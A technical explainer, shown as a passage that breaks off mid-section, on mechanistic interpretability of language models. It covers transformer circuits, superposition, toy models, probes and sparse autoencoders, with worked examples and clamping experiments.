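# Finding and counting the features and circuits of large language models

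## What is mechanistic interpretability looking for inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Its developers choose the network's architecture and training procedure. Training then sets billions of numerical parameters, and nobody specifies what they will compute. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by studying the inside of the trained network as well as its inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's most ambitious goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

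Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as a sentence being about Texas. A circuit is a set of connected steps the model uses to compute some features from others and produce its output.

### The path of one token

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and it processes the prompt as follows.

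Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer of the network reads from and adds to.

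The model predicts the next word from the vector for the last token, "is". At the start, this vector carries little beyond the identity of the word "is". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a transformer with no layers could only learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". In such a model, "Dallas" could not affect the prediction after "is".

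Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head compares a query vector, computed from the current token, with key vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. The comparison gives each of those tokens a weight. The head then reads part of each token's residual stream, takes a weighted average, and adds the result to the current token's stream. This is how information about "Dallas" and "capital" can reach the token "is".

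A feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), follows the attention heads and works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (the original design replaced negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

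Written as equations, with $h_{\ell}$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, one layer does this:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The $W$ and $b$ terms are learned parameters and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The equations leave out a step that rescales the vectors. Every layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the original embedding plus everything the attention heads and feed-forward layers added. This lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions and study each one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

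After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector for "is" into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities, and "Austin" gets the highest one.

### Neurons, features, latents and circuits

An activation vector is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, with no labels to show what the numbers represent. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces nearly a thousand such vectors in its residual stream alone.

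A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activation vectors. If $\phi$ is the direction for Texas, the product $\phi^{\top}h$, a weighted sum of the entries of the vector $h$, measures roughly how strongly $h$ represents Texas. This product could correlate with the concept by accident, without the model using it. Barez and colleagues therefore require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation change the model's behaviour in ways that fit the concept.

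Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test on the Dallas prompt. They identified groups of units that stood for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital", and interfered with them while the model ran. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. When they suppressed the Texas group and switched on the units for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step, although they also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

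The chain from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, is a circuit, which is a set of features or model components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Many published circuits consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers rather than features.

The units in the Dallas experiment belonged to a separate network, which the researchers had trained to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million units, only a few of them active at a time. The units of such a tool are called latents. A latent may match one of the model's features, cover only part of one, blend several, or reflect only how the tool was trained. Much of the literature, including Anthropic's papers, also calls latents "features". This causes confusion about counts, because researchers choose the number of latents before training, while the number of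 features, if there is such a number, is a property of the model.

### From image models to language models

Barez and colleagues trace the study of neural networks' inner workings back to the 1980s. They describe studies from the mid-2010s in which researchers inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" after these studies. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) says the phrase distinguished the work from methods that explained a model only by its inputs and outputs.

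The founding statement is an essay of March 2020 by a group at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks, which they called deliberately speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and tasks (universality).

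Their evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In one early layer they found a family of neurons that detect curves, each tuned to a different orientation, which together cover the full circle. To test this interpretation, they optimised images to excite one of these neurons and found that the images contained curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. When they rotated such a photograph, the neuron's response gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and it behaved much like the original.

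The circuit behind these neurons was also understandable. A five-by-five grid of weights links an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one, and the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later neuron therefore becomes more active when the earlier one detects pieces of a curve where they should be.

The essay offered much less evidence for universality. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four image networks and called this evidence anecdotal. If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a "periodic table of visual features" once and reuse it across models, but if it is mostly false, they must start again with every new model that matters.

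The move to language models began in December 2021, when Elhage and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, analyzed transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. They found attention heads that continue repeated sequences. When a token reappears in a text, such a head predicts that the token that followed it before will follow it again. The group left out the feed-forward layers partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, and they called this a major weakness of the work.

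### The comparison with a compiled program

Elhage and colleagues compared their task to trying to recover readable source code from a program's compiled binary. Olah worked out the comparison in detail in a June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The network's parameters correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. A neuron or feature direction corresponds to a variable.

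Comparing a network to a computer program explains why some researchers think it can be understood. Nobody could understand a large program by trying every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size. Programmers can understand it because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behavior, but they come without variable names, and a reader can't tell what a line such as `y = x + 5` means without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for. Olah therefore considers finding the network's variables the central task of the field.

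The comparison between neural networks and compiled software is loose, partly because the two are made differently. Programmers write source code and then compile it, whereas training goes directly from an objective to finished parameters. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a recorded talk, observes that there was never anything like source code in between. Researchers can only assume that a neural network has meaningful variables, whereas a reverse engineer of software knows they once existed because a person made them up.

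The other concerns the layout of memory. In an ordinary program, most bytes hold one thing, so it is fairly easy to see where a variable begins and ends. The residual stream has no such boundaries. Rotating its whole coordinate system and adjusting the parameters to match would give a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. Feed-forward layers looked more promising because their nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which could lead training to align features with neurons.

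### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Features often do not correspond to individual neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting something subtle that cats and cars share, and found that it was not. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make circuits hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 different connections that nobody can consider separately.

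The same essay describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Surprisingly, the next layer spreads this signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping it intact. The essay suggests that letting features overlap in this way allows the network to store more features than it has neurons, and calls the phenomenon superposition. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. There is much less doubt that neurons in language models are typically polysemantic.

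Researchers moved from interpreting individual neurons to learning a better set of units from the activations themselves. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few active latents out of a very large set, called a dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in both text and pictures. To check that the latents were not just copies of neurons, the team compared a random subset of latents from one dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to interpret, on average, than randomly chosen neurons.

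### Three questions about scale

Dictionaries gave the field a very large number of units that people can often interpret. Templeton and colleagues wrote, "We don't have an estimate of how many features there are". They also didn't know how they would recognise a complete set, or whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. These are two separate problems, and a third would arise even with a complete list.

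The number of features in a model depends on what counts as a feature, and researchers have not agreed on that. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things that papers call features, and attributes the inconsistency to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. Olah considered several definitions, and none fully satisfied him. If a feature is a property that a person can articulate, the count leaves out anything the model represents that people have no concept for. If it is any function of the input, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", and the count is meaningless. He preferred to think of features as the independent units into which a representation breaks up, or as the things that would each have their own neuron in a large enough network, but neither definition provides a way to count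 them.

Even an enormous dictionary of features can have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. It is also uncertain whether there is one correct list of features to complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a single direction can steer a model towards or away from declining a request. Finding that direction does not show that it is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

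To use a list of a model's features and circuits, someone would have to describe millions of entries, check the descriptions, and work out which entries matter for a given output. Templeton and colleagues expected the number of features and circuits to remain a challenge even if every other difficulty were solved. When Lindsey and colleagues studied Haiku with 30 million latents available, they got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they estimated that they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

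## How can a network represent more features than it has neurons?

### Features as directions

Most methods for finding features assume the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents a feature by adding a fixed direction to the activation vector, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. For $n$ features and a vector with $m$ entries:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

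Here $x$ is the text, $f_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ on that text (zero if the feature is absent), and $\phi_i$ is the feature's direction. If a passage is in French and mentions a dog, its activation vector contains some amount of the French direction plus some amount of the dog direction. The sum is linear, but the values can depend on the text in complicated ways. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg et al., 2026) distinguishes this claim about representation from a claim about access, which is that a linear readout can recover the values from the vector.

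*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect networks to represent features linearly, as directions. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so in a single step it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction. Word vectors also show this pattern. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Some features may not fit the pattern, since researchers have also found ones that seem to need several dimensions or a curve.

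A space with $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, models get past this limit by letting the directions overlap. The cost shows up when something reads a feature back. If every direction has length one, multiplying the activation vector by $\phi_i$ gives

$$\phi_i^{\top}h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(\phi_i^{\top}\phi_j)$$

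The sum on the right is interference, the error that other features cause because their directions overlap with this feature's direction. It can stay small because spaces with many dimensions contain a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, and because features are sparse. Each feature is absent from most inputs, and an absent feature adds nothing to the sum. For example, hardly any tokens in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King.

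The same reasoning applies to the neurons of a feed-forward layer and to the dimensions of the residual stream.

### Mixed neurons are not proof of overlap

The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. The observation is well supported. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and only 5,203 of them captured more than half of their neuron's variance. But neurons can also mix features that do not overlap at all, so superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemanticity.

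Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each neuron responds to one feature. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers both of them.

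Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to explain why they define superposition by the feature directions. A rotation changes what each neuron responds to but not the angles between the directions. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single readout recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

Neurons can also mix inputs as part of the computation. The forum post describes a four-neuron network that learned to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$, by approximating the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$ and taking the difference. Someone who varied $x$ and $y$ separately would find that the neurons respond to both and might call them polysemantic, but a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the mixing, since the network has four neurons and the problem has only two dimensions.

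### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a single number $h$ to store them in. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network assigns them the directions $+1$ and $-1$, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. It reads the first feature back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

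| Active features | Stored number | Values read back | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | $(1-p)^2$ |
| First only | 1 | 1 and 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| Second only | −1 | 0 and 1 | $p(1-p)$ |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 (wrong) | $p^2$ |

The readout fails only when both features are active. Its average squared error is therefore $p^2$ for each feature, while the variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$. The share of variance it explains is

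$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is about 99 per cent for features that are active one time in a hundred, and it approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

A linear readout does much worse. Half the variation in $h$ comes from the other feature, and a linear function cannot remove it. The best linear estimate of the first feature is $p + h/2$, which gives roughly one half when that feature is active and roughly minus one half when the other one is. It explains exactly half the variance, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a property may still be present in the activations even if a linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect the property) scores badly.

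The alternative to sharing is to store the first feature perfectly and always report zero for the second. This gives a total error of $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for the shared version, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. If each feature is active one time in a hundred ($p = 0.01$), sharing cuts the error by a factor of fifty.

### Three features in a plane

Three directions in a plane can sit at 120 degrees to one another, which makes the overlap between any two $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Suppose the features cannot be negative and only the first is active, with value 0.8. Multiplying the stored vector by the three directions gives 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, and the ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros. The readout is exactly right, as it is for any single active feature at any strength.

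If two features are active with value 1, the readout identifies the right pair but gives each a value of only 0.5. If all three are active with equal values, their directions cancel and the stored vector is zero, the same as when no feature is active. No readout can distinguish these two cases. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

### What small networks learn

These two examples use hand-picked directions. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements by itself. They generated artificial data with $n$ features, each of which was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They then trained a small network to compress the $n$ values into $m$ numbers and rebuild them:

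$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so the team could see which features a trained network had kept and how they overlapped. Training minimised the weighted squared error, $\sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When the features were not sparse, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions before the most important ones did as sparsity rose.

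Networks without the ReLU never did this. They always kept the $m$ most important features and dropped the rest. An approximate formula for their loss shows why:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|\phi_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(\phi_i^{\top}\phi_j)^2$$

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, every overlap adds error, and the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs that error. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is active, and in very sparse data most inputs have one active feature or none. Positive overlaps still add error, and neighbours in a regular pentagon overlap by about 0.31. The trained networks compensated by learning a slightly negative bias $b$, which cuts off small positive errors, and longer directions, which make up for the signal that the bias removes.

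The network switches abruptly between these outcomes. With two features and one dimension, the team varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Training either left that feature out, stored it in the direction opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension. The team also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly, and the switches occur where one arrangement's loss falls below another's. In a version without the bias, two common and important features can also end up pointing the same way, so that the network confuses them, according to an exact calculation by Tom McGrath that Shi and colleagues cite.

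Other toy models give similar results, though the conditions differ. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found that the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and some in between may share dimensions. In their model, sharing helps only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much rare, large values dominate, so sparse features often meet this condition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow networks dropped some features even when all were equally important and equally frequent, while wide networks kept them all.

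### Shapes, correlations and computation

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on 400 identical features in 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

$$D_i = \frac{\|\phi_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{\phi}_i^{\top}\phi_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{\phi}_i$ is $\phi_i$ rescaled to length one. A feature that overlaps with nothing scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores ½. As the team varied the sparsity, the scores clustered around a few fractions, each of which matched a geometric shape. Triangles put three features in two dimensions (⅔ each), tetrahedra four in three (¾), pentagons five in two (⅖), and square antiprisms eight in three (⅜). The shapes resemble solutions to an old problem about spreading electrons over a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible.

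The team thought this looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly a quirk of their set-up. They were probably right to be cautious, because the model that Scherlis and colleagues studied tends to form one large block of overlapping directions instead of many small shapes.

Real features are not independent, so the experiments with correlated features may matter more. When two features tended to occur together, the network learned to represent them in perpendicular directions if it had room, and in nearby directions if it did not. If it had room for only one direction, it represented their sum and lost the difference between them, leaving one feature where a person looking at the data would count two. Features that never occurred together usually ended up in opposite directions.

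These networks only store and return values. To see whether a network can also compute with overlapping features, the team trained one with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the data was sparse, the network computed useful approximations for more than 40 features by having them share neurons. The team therefore suggested that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

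### Mixing when there is room to spare

Neurons can also end up responding to several features because of how training starts. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity*. An earlier forum report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a toy model that resembles the network Elhage and colleagues used, but has at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on activity in the hidden layer. The penalty pushes each feature onto one neuron, usually the one that happened to respond to it most at the start.

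With $m$ neurons, two given features have a $1/m$ chance of starting out with the same favourite neuron. If both have the same sign there, they interfere and at least one is forced off. If they have opposite signs, the ReLU in the output layer removes the interference, as in the example with $+1$ and $-1$, and nothing in training separates them. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is then about

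$$\frac{n^2}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

The researchers trained networks on 256 features with between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this formula. It predicts about 64 mixed neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and still about four in one with 4,096, which has sixteen neurons for every feature. Eliminating mixed neurons by widening the network would take roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features. Changing how training begins or proceeds might eliminate them with fewer neurons.

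The result depends on the convenient assumption that only one feature is active at a time in the training data, so two features on the same neuron never cause an error. One commenter on the report predicted that the effect would shrink sharply, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. The result also depends on the penalty on activity, which is uncommon in practice, although the later paper found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

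A layer full of polysemantic neurons could therefore hold fewer features than it has neurons. Nobody knows how much of the mixing in real networks has this cause and how much comes from having too few neurons for the features.

### How much carries over to language models

The toy experiments prove that superposition happens in some trained neural networks, because the researchers made the features themselves and could check each direction against them. Researchers have no such list of features for a language model. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real models, but were much less sure that the geometry would.

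In the absolute-value networks, many neurons responded strongly to one main feature and weakly to several others. Neurons in language models often look similar, with a single feature accounting for their strongest activations and a mix of features for their weaker ones. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers had dedicated neurons for some high-level features. If that is right, the amount of superposition varies considerably within a single model.

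*Representational Capacity* (2026) goes further and treats sparse autoencoders as direct evidence of superposition. It argues that they find many more interpretable directions than a layer has dimensions, so the directions must overlap. The geometry is correct, but it shows superposition only if the latents are features of the model. Researchers choose the number of latents, so a large number is weak evidence that they are. Some researchers now argue that superposition was the wrong explanation to begin with.

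The toy model may also get a detail wrong. It penalises any positive interference in the output, however small, whereas a real network may ignore small errors. In work at Google DeepMind on Gemma-7B, an open language model, autoencoders that round small activations down to zero outperformed ones with a plain ReLU. The forum post on polysemanticity takes this as evidence that the toy model is wrong on this point in a way that matters in practice, though the DeepMind researchers did not interpret their result that way.

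Shi and colleagues' definition suggests a stricter test for a language model, which is to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions, using one readout and to a stated accuracy. This is easy to check in a toy network, but in a language model researchers must first work out what the features are and estimate their directions from the activations.

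## How are features extracted from a model?

### Probes and dictionaries

Researchers can train a probe to find out whether a language model represents a property of a text, such as being in French. They collect passages with and without the property, record the model's activation vector for each one, and fit a weighted sum of the vector's entries that separates the two groups. If the probe also classifies new passages correctly, a linear readout can recover the property from the activations.

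A model may not use a property that a probe can read from its activations. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random, untrained weights. Researchers therefore also have to intervene on the activations to test whether the model uses the property. Gurnee and colleagues used probes restricted to a few neurons and found single neurons that detect French. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss (the average prediction error) by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

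A probe needs a named property and labelled examples, so it can't reveal a property that nobody thought of testing. Dictionary learning uses a large collection of unlabelled activation vectors to search for a set of directions such that each vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. Researchers then read the passages on which each direction is active and try to work out what it stands for. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the vector has entries, which is too few to give each feature its own direction under superposition.

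### One pass through a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are a form of dictionary learning. To train one, researchers run the language model on a large body of text and save the activation vectors from one place in the network, such as the residual stream at the middle layer. The language model doesn't change after that. The autoencoder turns each saved vector $h$ into a list of latent values $z$, and turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original vector:

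$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ for each latent and applies the ReLU. The second is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise the average of

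$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the latent values and pushes most of them to zero. The researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

This example uses the activation vector $h = (2.0, 0.1, 1.0)$ and five latents. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is −0.1 for every latent, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

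| Latent | Direction | Direction times $h$ | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| 2 | (−0.50, 0.87, 0) | −0.91 | −1.01 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.50, −0.87, 0) | −1.09 | −1.19 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −1) | −1.00 | −1.10 | 0 |

Two of the five latents are active. The decoder adds 1.9 times the first direction to 0.9 times the fourth and gets $(1.9, 0, 0.9)$. Each entry is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.03. The penalty is $0.2 \times 2.8 = 0.56$, and the total loss is 0.59.

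Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every direction lowers $L$ by halving the penalty, even though the reconstruction stays the same. One way to prevent this is to keep every direction at length one, as in the example. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its direction.

### The one-layer model of 2023

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gave Anthropic's first detailed demonstration of the method, while other groups were testing the same idea. The team had earlier tried to train language models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

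They explain this result with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model splits its probability equally between two tokens in every context, and the average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts. The team concluded that changes to the architecture would not produce fully interpretable neurons and turned to decomposing trained models.

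The team also considered more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, but autoencoders were easier to run on very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself could not read, whereas an autoencoder's encoder has about the same computing power as a feed-forward layer. This argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that a later paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which repeats it, does not test it empirically.

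Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the feed-forward layer, and focused on one with 4,096 latents.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded in the same way, and the one that correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team trained a second model from a different random starting point, its dictionary contained a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

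The team chose the Arabic latent because Arabic script has its own characters, which made the latent easy to test. To judge typical latents, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only their strongest examples. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about what activated them. For latents it was 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The gap is large, but it comes from a single rater who was also an author.

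The latents could also have reflected patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To test this, the team randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. This autoencoder produced many latents for single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others.

### Clamping a latent

Researchers can test their interpretation of a latent by intervening on it and observing the model's output. This test is independent because the passages that activate the latent don't show its effect on the output, and training the autoencoder uses no information about the output. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations, the model gave lower probabilities to the correct Arabic tokens.

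Researchers can also clamp a latent, which means holding it at a chosen value $c$ while the model runs. If the latent's current value is $z_i$ and its direction is $d_i$, clamping changes the activation vector to

$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

and the later layers continue from $h'$. In the example above, clamping the fourth latent to 9, ten times its value of 0.9, would change the vector from $(2.0, 0.1, 1.0)$ to $(2.0, 0.1, 9.1)$.

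Templeton and colleagues tested their interpretation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. They clamped it to ten times its highest observed value and asked the model questions unrelated to bridges. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had based their interpretation on text where the latent was active and tested it on text where it was not, which makes the match between the interpretation and the model's behavior more convincing.

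A latent for errors in computer code passed a more demanding version of the test. It responded to misspelt variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

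These results are good evidence that the directions affect the model as their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence that each latent is one of the model's own units, because a direction that blends several related features, or lies at a slight angle to the right one, could steer the model in much the same way. Setting a latent to ten times its observed maximum also reveals little about what it does at its normal strength, so removing a latent where it is naturally active is a useful second test.

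### Shrinkage, dead latents and the redesigns

The L1 penalty is meant to reduce the number of active latents, but it also lowers the values of those that stay active, an effect called shrinkage. In the example, values of 2.0 and 1.0 would have given the best reconstruction, with an error of 0.01. The penalty would then have been 0.60 and the total loss 0.61, which is higher than the 0.59 for values of 1.9 and 0.9. More generally, if a single latent should have the value $a$, the loss is lowest at $a - \lambda/2$. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports shrinkage of up to about 25 per cent of the activations' magnitude in a small language model, Pythia 70M.

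The first design also produces dead latents, which never activate over a large sample of text. The ReLU is flat below zero, so a latent whose input is negative on every example gets no training signal and cannot recover. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these latents to match activation vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Even so, about 65 per cent of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead.

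Several redesigns change how the encoder decides which latents are active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latent values and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}})), \qquad L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

With $k = 2$, the example gives 2.0 and 1.0, with no shrinkage. The researchers also choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach the number they want.

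TopK alone does not prevent dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents could die without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's directions, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With both changes, only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in a dictionary for GPT-4 were dead.

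TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complicated the token's context is. BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing only the average over a batch of tokens. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$:

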